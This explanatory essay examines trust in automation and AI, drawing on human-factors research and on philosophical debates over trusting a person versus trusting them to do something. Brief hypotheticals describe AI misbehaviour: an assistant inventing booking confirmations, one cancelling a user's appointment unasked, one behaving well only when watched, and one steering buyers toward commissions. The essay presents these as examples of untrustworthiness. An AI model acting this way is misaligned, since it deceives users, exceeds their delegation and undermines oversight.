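# Trusting a machine and trusting what it does: how people judge automation and AI systems from their performance

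## What is the difference between trusting a machine and trusting what it does?

Psychologists and engineers who research trust in automation study how people decide when to depend on a machine. Automation here means technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, such as an autopilot, a pump controller in a factory or a chatbot. People often depend on such technology when they should not, which researchers call misuse, or reject it when it would help, which they call disuse. Researchers study trust because it helps to explain both. The engineers John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected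 automatic controllers that could have been useful.

Suppose someone uses an AI assistant to translate business letters into Portuguese. A bilingual colleague checks the first thirty translations and finds them correct, so the user sends the thirty-first unchecked. A week later, the user gives the same assistant a credit card number and asks it to book a trip to Lisbon, reasoning that it is reliable.

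To send the letter, the user only had to trust one more translation, of a kind the assistant had already produced thirty times. This is trust in an action, the expectation that a system will perform a particular task or give a correct particular output. The booking is different because the assistant had never booked anything for this user. The translations are evidence about the booking only if they reflect some lasting quality, such as general competence, that would show in both jobs. The user now has trust in the agent, an attitude to the system itself that extends to actions not yet seen. ("Agent" here means whatever acts on a person's behalf, human or machine.) This shift is easy to miss because "reliable" can describe what is trusted in either case. Philosophers debate a similar distinction, between "A trusts B" and "A trusts B to do X".

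### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A person who doesn't depend on a machine, or who has nothing to lose, therefore has no occasion to trust it. The definition does not specify whether the agent will help with a particular task or in general, so it leaves room for both kinds of trust.

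Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable or the state of being at risk. To sort these definitions, Lee and See use a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They class trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, in which the user acts in a way that makes success depend on the assistant.

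Trust and reliance do not always go together. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also affects reliance. In one study that Lee and See review, errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident that they knew the streets, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. In another, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did. Reliance without trust is just as common. A traveller with no other translator will use a translation that looks doubtful. Seeing a user hand the Lisbon booking to the assistant therefore does not show that the user trusts it, since the fare may be refundable.

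### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See group the information that supports trust in automation under three headings. One is performance, which is what the automation does now and has done in the past, including its reliability, its predictability and its ability to meet the operator's goals. Ability is always ability at a particular task, so trust based on performance varies with the task and the situation. The thirty translations are information about performance at translating letters.

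Process is how the automation operates, and in particular whether its algorithms suit the situation. Here attention shifts from specific behaviours to qualities that the person attributes to the machine, and trust is, in Lee and See's words, "in the agent and not in the specific actions of the agent". They write that it therefore relies on "dispositional attributions and inferences drawn from the performance of the agent". A dispositional attribution explains behaviour by a lasting property of the agent rather than by the situation. A user makes one by putting the good translations down to a competent assistant rather than to thirty easy letters.

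Purpose is why the automation exists and whether its current use is within what its designers intended. Lee and See match the three bases of trust to qualities that support trust between people: performance to ability, process to integrity (keeping to acceptable principles) and purpose to benevolence.

Process is the least clearly defined of these ideas. Lee and See connect it with integrity but also with understandability, the degree to which an operator can follow what the algorithms do. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) also ties process to understandability, as well as to dependability, the extent to which people can count on a system to do its job. These are different things to know about a system. An engineer who has studied the design of a pump controller can work out what it will do in a state that has never occurred, without judging its character. An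 office worker with a chatbot can't study its design this way and must guess from its outputs. Both may trust the machine in situations its record doesn't cover, but only the engineer can base that trust on how the machine works.

Automation has no intentions and so cannot be benevolent, which makes purpose a difficult basis for trusting it. Lee and See answer that a machine embodies its designers' intentions. A written description of what a machine is for can therefore support trust before the machine has done anything, and the bases of trust need not develop in a fixed order. People may also attribute motives to a machine, particularly one that speaks.

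People can infer one basis of trust from another. Good performance suggests a sound mechanism, and the mechanism gives some indication of what the designer intended. People can also reason in the other direction, from a known purpose to a probable mechanism and then to expected results. Trust falls when the results contradict what they inferred. It tends to be more stable when it rests on several bases than when it rests on only one.

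It is less certain how well this scheme fits current AI. According to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of the field, early models based trust mainly on technical performance, and advances in AI have since widened the research to include inferred intentions and the ethics of a system's actions. Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, argue that capable, interactive AI challenges the older picture of a high-performing machine with a well-defined task and a human supervisor. Purpose is probably the basis for trust that loses the most value. An operator learns a good deal from knowing that a controller was designed to control a pump, but a user who knows that a general-purpose assistant was designed to help with almost anything learns very little about whether it can book a trip. Much of the discussion of trust in AI still relies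 on frameworks from automation, which *Trust in AI Revisited* describes as largely theoretical and insufficiently validated.

### Dispositions of the machine and of the user

A disposition, in the ordinary sense, is a property that shows in how a thing behaves under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) begins with a glass, which is disposed to shatter when struck. Striking is the stimulus condition and shattering is the manifestation. A glass that nobody ever strikes is still fragile, because fragility concerns what would happen if it were struck. A glass in thick packing can survive a blow, and on the usual view it is still fragile, though some philosophers disagree.

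A thing doesn't need a mind to have a tendency, so the idea applies to machines too. An assistant might tend to invent a confirmation number whenever an airline's website fails to load. Translating letters would never reveal this, however many it translated, because the task doesn't involve loading an airline's website. And if the bilingual colleague quietly corrects the assistant's mistakes before the user sees them, the corrections hide its tendency to make them, just as the packing hides the glass's fragility by keeping it from breaking.

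Hoff and Bashir (2015), who extended Lee and See's work, use "dispositional" in another sense. Their "dispositional trust" is a trait of the user, a person's "overall tendency to trust automation, independent of context or a specific system". Miller, Kraus and colleagues quote this definition in *More Than a Feeling* (2021) but call the trait "propensity to trust", which avoids the confusion.

Hoff and Bashir's scheme has two further layers, situational and learned trust. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) summarises situational trust as depending on factors such as task difficulty, workload and risk, and on the user's passing states, such as mood. Learned trust comes from what the user knows of the system. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024), which applies the scheme to AI coding assistants, follows Hoff and Bashir in dividing learned trust into an initial part, formed before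 use from reputation and similar systems, and a dynamic part that changes with use. Trusting an action and trusting an agent both fall under learned trust, and the scheme has no separate term for either. Thirty good translations would raise learned trust whether the user expected the next one to be good or concluded that the system was generally competent.

An experiment by Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues, in *Do you still trust me?* (2020), shows that "dispositional trust" is separate from any judgment of a machine. In each of six rounds, 49 students lent money to a "runner", either a person or a small humanoid robot, that collected boxes in a virtual maze. The runner promised to return the loan plus half of the earnings. The payments matched the promise in the first three rounds and fell short in the fourth and fifth. To measure dispositional trust, the researchers gave the students statements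 about people in general, such as "Trust others", so the score did not include any view of the robot. To measure trust in the partner, they used a different questionnaire after each round, with items such as "The runner is dependable". Trust in the partner rose while the runner kept its promise and dropped after the first short payment, and a student's dispositional trust score helped to predict these changes.

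### How much of the machine, and how deep

Lee and See describe the basis of trust along two dimensions that readers can easily run together. Level of detail concerns what a person trusts, which may be an entire system, one function or a single mode of that function. Attributional abstraction concerns the supporting information, which ranges from demonstrated competence at one end to intentions at the other. Performance, process and purpose are points along this range. The dimensions cross, as the beliefs of different users about the assistant illustrate:

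| What the user trusts | Performance | Process | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole assistant | It got 80 of its last 100 tasks right | It works carefully, whatever the task | Its makers built it to serve its users |
| The translation function | Its last thirty letters were correct | It keeps to the sense of the original | Its makers meant it for business letters |
| Formal mode only | It has never used the wrong form of address | It applies the rules of politeness consistently | Its makers added it for official correspondence |

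Mistakes arise in the top left cell. A user who counts 80 successes in 100 tasks and expects the next task to go well trusts the whole system, but is only forecasting its outputs and attributes nothing to the assistant beyond a success rate. Someone else may hold a firm view about the character of one small mode and have no opinion on the rest. Trust in a whole system is therefore separate from trust in the agent, and a questionnaire that asks "How much do you trust the system?" does not distinguish them.

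Research on trust between people gives some reason to think that level of detail matters. Lee and See cite work by Couch and Jones that found no reliable relationship between general trust and trust in specific people. They also cite a study in which employees' trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on perceived support and justice. Trust in one would therefore be a poor guide to trust in the other.

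### When trust fits the machine

Lee and See use several terms for the match between trust and capability, and an invented example can show how they differ. Suppose the assistant gets 95% of translations and 65% of bookings right, and the user asks for equal numbers of each, so its overall success rate is 80%. Suppose also that the user's trust is the success rate they expect.

Calibration is the match between trust and capability. Trust above capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. A user who expects the assistant to succeed 80% of the time at every task is perfectly calibrated for the system as a whole, but overtrusts the bookings by 15 percentage points and distrusts the translations by the same amount. This user's trust has low functional specificity because it reflects the whole system rather than its separate functions.

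Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. A user's trust has poor resolution if they expect a system to get 82% of translations and 78% of bookings right when its actual success rates differ by 30 points. The user knows which task the system does better but greatly underestimates the difference.

Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time. Suppose an airline redesigns its website, and an assistant's success rate for bookings falls from 65% to 25% for two days. If a user's trust moves halfway to the current rate each day, the user expects 45% after one day and 35% after two. When the assistant's makers fix the fault and the rate returns to 65%, the user still expects 35%, and so distrusts a function that works as well as it did before. With high temporal specificity, trust would have dropped to 25% and returned to 65% as soon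 as the rate did.

The halving rule is made up, but real trust seems to lag in roughly this way. Lee and See review research in which a first-order differential equation could account for changes in operators' trust after a fault. The largest effect was immediate, and the rest faded exponentially. The equation's time constant describes how quickly trust adjusts. The time-series model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in the operators' overall patterns of reliance, so the lag affected their behavior as well as their trust.

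All of these measures compare trust with a known capability. The assistant's success rate on bookings is 65%, which a user could find by keeping count. Trust in the agent also covers requests the user has not yet made, so it would have to be compared with the assistant's success rate across all of them. The user cannot work out that rate from thirty correct letters.

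## Is trusting someone more basic than trusting them to do something?

A person may trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after a child. The same person may also trust the neighbour with no task in mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, the philosopher Horsburgh first drew this distinction in 1960. Philosophers call "A trusts B to do X" three-place trust, because it has three blanks to fill, and "A trusts B" two-place trust. They also recognise one-place trust, "A is trusting", which describes someone's attitude to people in general.

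Philosophers agree that people trust in all these ways but disagree about which form explains the others. If three-place trust is basic, trusting a neighbour consists of trusting them to water the plants, return the ladder and so on. If two-place trust is basic, people trust a neighbour to water the plants because they trust the neighbour. The two views differ most about tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

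### The standard analysis

Most philosophers start with the three-place form, in which one person trusts another to do something. Faulkner (2015) opposes this view in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic*, and names Annette Baier (1986), Richard Holton (1994), Karen Jones (1996) and Katherine Hawley (2014) among the many who focus on the three-place form. Kelsall (2022) adds Russell Hardin (2002) in *‘Trusting-to’ and ‘Trusting-as’*.

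These writers generally agree that trusting people involves more than relying on them. In Baier's example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular walks. If Kant had stayed at home one day, he would have misled them but not betrayed them, because they relied on his habits without trusting him. The writers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. Baier thinks it is an expectation of goodwill, while Hawley thinks it is a belief that the other person has made a commitment.

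On the standard view, trusting someone (two-place trust) comes from trusting them to do something (three-place trust). For Hawley, A trusts B to do X when A believes B has a commitment to do X and relies on B to do it for that reason. Trusting B is then relying on B to meet whatever commitments B has. Hardin treats "A trusts B" as shorthand for many statements of the form "A trusts B to do X".

De Fine Licht and Brülde (2021), in *On Defining "Reliance" and "Trust"*, choose the three-place form for practical reasons. They want a definition of trust that helps researchers explain cooperation and helps everyone else decide which kinds of trust to promote, and they think statements that name a task do this best. That is a good reason to study three-place trust, but it does not show that two-place trust consists of it.

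### Faulkner's case for the attitude

Faulkner gives five arguments that the one-place and two-place forms are more basic. One concerns what the sentences mean, and its steps are as follows:

1. "A trusts B to do X" reports an action, A's relying on B, and adds that A does this with, and because of, a trusting attitude. It is therefore "metaphysically hybrid", a mixture of action and attitude.
2. "A trusts B" reports only an attitude, and implies that A thinks B trustworthy.
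3. "A trusts B" does not mean that A trusts B to do everything, because all trust has limits. It does not mean that A trusts B to do everything on some shorter list either, because there is no particular way in which A must rely on B for it to be true.
4. If A trusts B, there must be something that A trusts B to do. But A can trust B to do something without trusting B more generally.
5. Two-place trust is therefore more basic than three-place trust.

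Faulkner then argues in the same way that one-place trust is even more basic. A trusting person has faith in people in general, rather than trusting everyone or everyone on some list.

Step 4 gives the conclusion little support, because two-place trust could consist of many instances of three-place trust and still imply them in the way Faulkner describes. Similarly, wherever there is a forest there is a tree, but one tree does not make a forest, even though forests consist of trees. Faulkner's argument therefore depends on the claims that three-place trust is a hybrid and that no list of tasks could replace "A trusts B".

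Two more of the arguments concern distrust. A customer who trusts a car mechanic does not ask for a second quote. The same customer does not trust the mechanic to deliver the post, but this is not distrust, because delivering post is not the mechanic's job. Three-place trust can thus be missing only because nobody is relying on anyone. Faulkner thinks that trust in a person is more closely opposed to distrust. A customer who stops presuming that the mechanic's quotes are honest now distrusts the mechanic. Likewise, people who leave a diary on a desk because they trust their parents come to distrust them once they stop presuming that the diary is safe.

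In *Trust and Distrust*, D'Cruz replies that these examples show only that losing trust leads to distrust. Someone can also neither trust nor distrust their colleagues with financial planning. Even losing trust may leave a person undecided. Suppose someone learns that a colleague with a solid record had no feasible choice but to be reliable. The record no longer supports trust, but it gives no grounds for distrust.

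Faulkner also argues from trustworthiness. Suppose someone asks to borrow a friend's car for a plan that will lead to no good, and the friend refuses. The friend has not done what the borrower trusted them to do, but has done the trustworthy thing. So a trustworthy person can't just be someone who does what others trust them to do. Someone who trusts a friend in the two-place sense expects the friend to do whatever is right, and still expects this after the refusal.

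The last argument concerns infants. Baier held that an account of trust should not require abilities that a small child lacks. In Faulkner's view, trusting someone to do something involves imagining how that person sees one's dependence on them. An infant can't do that, but it can have a simple confidence in its mother. Jones also came to think that three-place analyses leave something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* mentions her 2004 objection that they fail to account for "basal trust", a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines.

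### Is three-place trust partly an action?

In a 2021 reply to Faulkner, Harold Noonan argues that three-place trust is an attitude too, because people can have it without relying on anyone. Suppose someone knows a shopkeeper well and trusts the shopkeeper to deliver orders reliably, but never buys anything because the shop sells nothing they want. On Noonan's account, this trust consists of the belief that the shopkeeper has a commitment to deliver and the belief that the shopkeeper will meet the commitment because they recognise it. *The Metaphysics of Trust* judges Noonan's reply an adequate rebuttal.

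Noonan's other example is a host who has already bought everything for a party. A friend who needs to feel useful offers to bring the drinks, and the host accepts out of kindness. The host trusts the friend to bring them but, Noonan says, does not rely on the friend at all. *The Metaphysics of Trust* replies that the host does rely on the friend in a way, because the host wants to boost the friend's confidence and that will only work if the friend brings the drinks. This reply doesn't work for the shopkeeper, since the person who never buys anything has no goal that depends on the deliveries. The shopkeeper example therefore seems to show that three-place trust need not include an action.

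Noonan also thinks that two-place trust may derive from three-place trust. Whether a father trusts his son depends on what he trusts his son to do, across a range of actions that the context determines. These might be actions that affect the family's wellbeing, such as giving his father a lift. Nobody has to list the actions in advance, which answers Faulkner's objection that no fixed list is adequate.

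Noonan treats Faulkner's other examples similarly. To distrust a postman is to believe that the postman has a commitment to deliver the post and to doubt that they will meet it, perhaps because they are afraid of the dog. The customer does not believe that the mechanic has this commitment, and so does not distrust the mechanic over the post. A father who refuses to lend his reckless son the car is still trustworthy, because a father has no commitment to help his son into danger. Noonan suggests that infants trust their mothers as dogs trust their masters to feed them, by expecting that someone will do something, which requires no thoughts about commitments.

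These replies remove most of the contrast Faulkner drew between attitude and action. They do less to show that two-place trust derives from three-place trust, and Noonan claims only that Faulkner has not ruled this out. A full list of a patient's symptoms may settle which disease the patient has, but the disease still causes the symptoms. Similarly, a full list of what the father trusts his son to do might settle whether he trusts his son, even if that trust is the reason he trusts him to do those things. Noonan also needs to explain why giving lifts belongs on the list but winning at chess does not. The obvious explanation is that giving lifts shows whether the son cares about his family, and this already relies on a view of what the son is like.

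### Trust compared with love and distrust

Holton had worked with the three-place form in 1994, but in 2017 he and Jacopo Domenicucci argued that trust is fundamentally a two-place relation, comparing it to love and friendship. Hardly anyone, they wrote, would explain Antony's love for Cleopatra as love for her wit, her beauty or anything else that could fill a third blank. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a defender of the standard view can accept this about love and deny that trust is similar. In *Faith, Trust, and Proportionate Resilience*, Fischer (2024) adds that Antony can love Cleopatra without loving her spending habits, and that trust can have exceptions too. Fischer suggests that two-place trust may begin when people stop listing what they trust someone with and start listing the exceptions.

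Domenicucci and Holton also argued that trust explains reliance, so the two can't be the same thing. Someone lends a friend a car because they trust the friend not to damage it. They start to rely on the friend only when they lend the car, so reliance can't be their reason for lending it. This is a good argument against treating trust as a kind of reliance, but it does not support the two-place form, because trusting a friend not to damage a car is three-place trust.

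Their idea of discretion helps their case more. They said that trusting people typically means leaving them free to decide how to act, judge or feel, which is hard to describe as trusting them to do one particular thing. *The Metaphysics of Trust* objects that an owner who doesn't care what happens to a car can also let someone use it however they like, without trusting them. An owner who trusts the borrower relies on them to use their freedom well. Even a parent who lets a teenager learn from mistakes relies on the teenager to make use of the opportunity. On this view, trusting someone always involves relying on them to do something, though it may be very general.

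The same paper proposes that the basic form of trust has four places: A, in doing Y, trusts B to do X, where both actions are part of a joint activity. For example, a climber, in letting go of a handhold, trusts a partner to hold the rope. The paper adds that climbers may do this even while distrusting their partners, if they have no other way out of a tricky spot. Anyone who separates trust from reliance, as Lee and See do, would say that such a climber relies on the partner without trusting them. The example is therefore weak evidence that trusting behaviour comes before the attitude of trust.

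Domenicucci and Holton argue from the grammar of distrust. English speakers say that they distrust a person, but not that they distrust a person to do something. If distrust is an attitude toward a person, then trust, as its opposite, probably is too.

Several philosophers have nevertheless defined distrust in the three-place form. Hawley holds that distrusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it but not relying on them to meet it. Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, offers another theory of distrusting someone to do something. Meena Krishnamurthy (2015) studied Martin Luther King's distrust of white moderates and defined it as a confident belief that they would not act as justice required. D'Cruz doubts that distrust is usually so specific. A patient may suspect a doctor of being inattentive, or too open to favours from drug companies,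 without expecting the doctor to fail at any particular duty.

But D'Cruz doesn't think distrust always covers the whole person either. A homeowner may distrust someone with the wiring but not with the plumbing. D'Cruz therefore considers a form between the other two, "X distrusts Y in domain D", and argues in *Trust within Limits* that "X trusts Y in domain D" is the basic form of trust.

Distrust tends to spread from one domain to others. If the homeowner thinks the person offered to do the wiring without knowing their own limits, the homeowner will also doubt their offer to do the plumbing. If the person seems not to care whether the house burns down, the homeowner will distrust them with almost everything. D'Cruz thinks trust, by contrast, easily stays within one domain. If trust and distrust differ in this way, the form of one is a poor guide to the form of the other, which weakens the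 argument from grammar.

### Doing something through trust in someone

In *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, Hinchman agrees that trusting someone to do something depends on a deeper kind of trust, but holds that this deeper trust also involves an action, by the person who trusts. This trust has the form "A does X through trust in B". A may believe what B says, follow B's advice or plan around B's promise. A may also rest assured that B will organise a picnic, and do nothing further.

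According to Hinchman, trust and mere reliance rest on different reasons. People who merely rely on someone typically do so because of that person's record. People who trust someone believe the relationship itself gives them a reason to, namely that the other person will respond to their needs. They do not need evidence that the person is reliable, but they would stop trusting if they found evidence that the person is unreliable.

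Hinchman illustrates this with three farmers. Ben promises to harvest the crops of Albert and Andrew, who have to travel. Then locusts attack Ben's farm and threaten Albert's next door, so Ben fights the locusts and harvests neither friend's crops. He owes Andrew, who lives farther away, an apology, but he owes Albert only an explanation, because harvesting in the swarm would have damaged Albert's crops more than leaving them alone. Ben did not betray Albert's trust, even though he did not do what Albert trusted him to do. If Albert had trusted Ben simply to harvest, he would have had to plan for the chance that Ben would harvest among the locusts.

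A defender of the standard view could say that Albert trusted Ben to do something broader, such as look after the crops, and that Faulkner's borrower trusted the friend to do whatever was right. But trusting someone to do whatever is right is what Faulkner means by two-place trust. The standard view therefore gets closer to the view it opposes as it describes the task more broadly.

### Why trustworthiness seems to be more than reliability

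Kelsall uses a related distinction to explain why a reliable person may not seem trustworthy. In one example, John tells a secret to Charlie, who he thinks is a close friend. Charlie dislikes John and keeps the secret only because John is rich and well connected. John can rely on Charlie, but would feel betrayed if he found out why Charlie kept the secret. Many philosophers conclude that trustworthiness requires a good motive, such as goodwill.

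Kelsall thinks that what trustworthiness requires beyond reliability depends on the relationship and doesn't come from trust itself. John trusts Charlie to keep a secret, which Kelsall calls "trusting-to", but he also trusts Charlie as a friend, which Kelsall calls "trusting-as". Friends should act out of goodwill, so Charlie fails John as a friend if he keeps the secret without goodwill. A beggar who trusts a devout Christian to keep a vow of charity expects the Christian to act from a sense of duty, but need not expect affection.

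Kelsall also compares two characters from *Dracula*. In his version, Renfield serves Dracula out of fear and a desire for immortality, and these motives never fail. Van Helsing helps his friends because he cares about them, but in extreme circumstances someone might persuade him to abandon them. Kelsall accepts that Renfield is in one sense more trustworthy, because he is more certain to do what Dracula wants. But Dracula cannot trust him as a friend, and Kelsall thinks trust between friends is a better kind of trust.

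This account does not settle which form of trust is more basic. Kelsall concedes that trusting someone as a friend might be no more than expecting certain actions and motives from them. But his examples show that those expectations would have to include motives, which a record of kept secrets does not reveal.

### A sum, a generalisation or a ground

Suppose a friend has kept nine secrets and arrived late for nine dinners. Someone who knows this may well trust the friend, but not trust them to be punctual. There are at least three ways to understand that trust.

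Trusting someone could be a sum of predictions, one for each task. That would explain how people can trust a friend who is often late, since punctuality can be left out of the sum. But most people who trust a friend would also call that friend if they fell ill abroad and needed someone to deal with the hospital, even if they had never made a prediction about hospitals.

Trust in a friend could be a generalisation from the friend's past conduct. Such a generalisation does extend to new tasks, but not very well. A friend who has come through on nine of eighteen occasions seems as likely as not to help with the hospital. Two narrower generalisations, that the friend keeps secrets and that the friend is late, fit the record better, but they don't show whether helping with the hospital is more like keeping a secret or being on time.

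Or the trust could be a view of what the friend is like, which serves as a ground for predictions. If the friend is loyal but disorganised, that explains both the secrets and the dinners. It also gives a reason to expect help with the hospital, though the friend may be late. Faulkner gives two-place trust this role when he writes that the fundamental explanation of why X trusts Y to do something "is simply that X trusts Y". A ground can support more predictions than a generalisation, but it can also be wrong in more ways. For example, the friend may have kept the secrets because they were uninteresting, rather than out of loyalty.

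Asking a stranger for the time is different, because the person asking has no view of what the stranger is like and will probably never see them again. In Fischer's similar example, people follow a stranger's directions for a few minutes, begin to doubt them when the junctions don't match, and ask someone else. Fischer calls such trust barely distinguishable from reliance, and holds that nobody can infer two-place trust from an instance of three-place trust.

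Faulkner could say that people who ask strangers for the time have one-place trust, a faith in people generally. A simpler explanation is that they know most people carry a phone that shows the time and have no reason to lie about it. If so, they need only predict that the stranger will answer correctly, and not every case of three-place trust rests on two-place trust.

The examples of the friend and the stranger suggest that neither form of trust is more basic in every case. How trust arises is also a separate question from what it later explains. A person may come to trust a friend by watching them keep nine secrets, as the standard view suggests, and then tell them a tenth because of that trust, as Faulkner suggests.

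### Does checking destroy trust?

Baier compared trust to a fragile plant that may not survive an inspection of its roots. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts a colleague to drive straight home after work, but secretly follows the colleague's car to make sure. This person seems to have stopped trusting. Trusting someone means accepting some risk of being let down, but the follower is trying to remove that risk and, in Hinchman's terms, can no longer rest assured.

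Other precautions seem compatible with trust. A parent who lends a teenager the car for a summer job may buy extra insurance, which limits the cost of an accident but doesn't involve monitoring the driver. A little monitoring is probably compatible with trust too, though philosophers have found it hard to specify how much is too much.

How much trust a person needs also depends on the stakes. In Fischer's example, someone's trust in a friend has a strength of 0.8. That is more than enough for matters with a value of 0.4 to 0.6, and contrary evidence will not easily shake it. For a very sensitive secret with a value of 0.8, it is only just enough, so the person might look for reassurance about that secret without trusting the friend any less.

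Checking can also do damage through what it communicates. Faulkner argues that trusting a partner not to have an affair is self-defeating, because it shows the partner that one does not simply presume their faithfulness. Noonan answers that only announcing the trust would do this. But someone who discovers that their partner has been reading their messages learns the same thing without any announcement. When a bank requires two people to count the money in a till, neither learns anything about what the other thinks, because the rule applies to everyone.

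Much of the disagreement comes from treating trust in an act and trust in a person alike. A customer who compares every quote from a mechanic with one from another garage may be confident that each quote is fair, but this confidence comes from the comparison. Trust in the mechanic would let the customer accept quotes without comparing them. The customer may have that trust too, but doesn't rely on it while checking every quote.

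A customer who checks one in ten of a mechanic's quotes has to trust the mechanic on the other nine, and treats the checked quote as evidence about the mechanic. It is good evidence only if the mechanic doesn't know which quotes the customer will check, or would be honest even if they knew.

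## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

Philosophers often use machines to illustrate the difference between trust and reliance. Holton wrote in 1994 that people feel disappointed when a machine fails but betrayed when someone they trust lets them down. Jones wrote in 1996 that an old car is "reliable rather than trustworthy". In *Trust in Technological Systems*, Nickel (2011) quotes both remarks and disagrees with them. If Holton and Jones are right, a user who says they trust an AI assistant is either predicting its outputs or mistaken about what it is.

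### What the demanding accounts ask of a machine

In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier distinguishes trust, which depends on someone's goodwill, from reliance on their habits, fear or self-interest. After someone has poisoned food in a local shop, customers may still rely on the shopkeeper to take precautions, because poisonings are bad for profits. They also trust the shopkeeper if they think the shopkeeper wants them to be safe. An AI assistant that translates every letter correctly can be relied on, but it meets Baier's condition for trust only if it can wish its user well.

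Baier also compares trusting to entrusting, in which people hand over something they value along with some discretion about how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, "however great his good will". This part of her account applies easily to machines. An AI assistant that books a trip to Lisbon and cancels the user's dental appointment to make room for it has overstepped in the same way, whether or not it has motives.

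For Jones, people who deserve trust are also moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. This takes a will, but Jones interprets "will" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies, and concludes that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This excludes machinery but not everything artificial. A firm has no feelings apart from those of its staff, so perhaps an artificial agent doesn't need feelings of its own. An AI assistant might then qualify if it responded in the right way to being counted on. For example, if a user mentions that a letter will go to a court unchecked, the assistant might recheck the legal terms and point out the one most likely to be wrong.

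For Hawley, trust requires a commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example in which someone regularly brings too much lunch to work and a colleague eats the leftovers. The colleague relies on the leftovers but has no right to complain on a day when there are none. If the two had arranged to eat together, the colleague could expect an apology. A shelf that gives way under a vase has broken no commitment. An assistant that promises a reminder at nine is harder to classify, because it uses the words people use to make commitments but may not be able to make one.

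Holton's condition is a readiness to feel betrayed, which is a fact about the person who trusts. A user who would feel betrayed on learning that a chatbot had invented a booking reference meets it. The feeling may be inappropriate, so whether people trust machines is a separate question from whether they should. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people treat AI systems as social agents. In one study, participants said it made sense to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or a number. Everett and colleagues point out that people may think this way even if trust in AI is a conceptual mistake.

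### Ryan's argument that people can only rely on AI

In 2019, a European Commission expert group called for AI that people can trust. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) replies that AI is not the kind of thing that people can trust. Ryan divides trust into five parts. Someone who trusts another person to do something is confident that they will do it, believes they are competent, is vulnerable to what they do, may feel betrayed if they fail, and has some view of their motives.

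AI can satisfy the first three parts of trust. A passenger may be confident in a self-driving car, think it competent and be at risk if it crashes. Ryan argues that AI cannot satisfy the other two. If trust requires goodwill, a machine that feels nothing cannot be trusted. If trust instead rests on what the other party ought to do, that party must be a suitable target for blame, and an AI system cannot take responsibility for its actions. On what Ryan calls the rational account, trust is only a prediction and motives do not matter. AI can be trusted in this sense, but Ryan regards this as reliance.

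Ryan uses an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter to distinguish trust from prediction. A sexist employer treats female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can predict that he will behave well, but they do not trust him. The example shows that trust requires more than prediction, but not that the additional requirement is a feeling. The staff have reason to worry about what the employer would do without the threat of sanctions. A machine that behaved well only under observation would have a similar defect, and engineers could look for it without deciding whether the machine feels anything.

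Someone who thinks trust requires goodwill could reply that the staff would not trust the employer even if the sanctions were permanent, because they want his respect as well as his good behaviour. Few people want respect from a translation program, though some may want it from a chatbot they confide in.

Ryan limited the argument to narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, because Ryan considered general AI speculative in 2020. Today's general-purpose assistants are not narrow, but their range alone doesn't refute the argument, since a system could perform thousands of tasks without feeling anything or bearing any responsibility. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* defends the same conclusion for medicine, where patients may have to rely on AI systems that, on this view, they cannot trust.

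Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy lets its makers avoid responsibility. A car manufacturer should not be able to blame a crash on the car's own decisions. This is a good reason to hold manufacturers responsible, but it does not rule out trusting the car. A patient can trust a surgeon and still hold the hospital liable for the surgeon's mistakes.

Reserving trust for agents also has a drawback. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI*, points out that it limits people's ability to distrust things that are not agents. A shopping assistant might always steer customers to whichever product pays the highest commission. Calling this assistant unreliable would be wrong, but "distrust" seems the right word for what a well-informed customer would feel.

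### Function instead of motive

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, try to explain trustworthiness without appealing to psychology. They argue that people can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, even if cars have neither goodwill nor character. On their account, being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations. For example, a babysitter is trustworthy at feeding the children to the degree that she is disposed to meet her obligation to feed them.

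Machines get their obligations from their functions. A heart should pump blood because earlier hearts benefited animals by pumping blood, which helps explain why hearts still exist. Simion and Kelp call this an etiological function, one that comes from a history of success. Cutting is a knife's etiological function because people kept making knives after earlier ones cut well. A knife also has a design function, which comes from what its maker intended. If the two functions conflict, the etiological function takes priority.

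This priority matters when a design is bad. A cancer-detection system might have a design that prevents it from recognising the simplest tumours. If a machine's design supplies its commitments, as someone applying Hawley's account to machines might say, this system would be just as trustworthy as one that finds the simple tumours, because it does everything its design specifies. Simion and Kelp can call it less trustworthy, because finding tumours is part of why cancer-detection systems exist.

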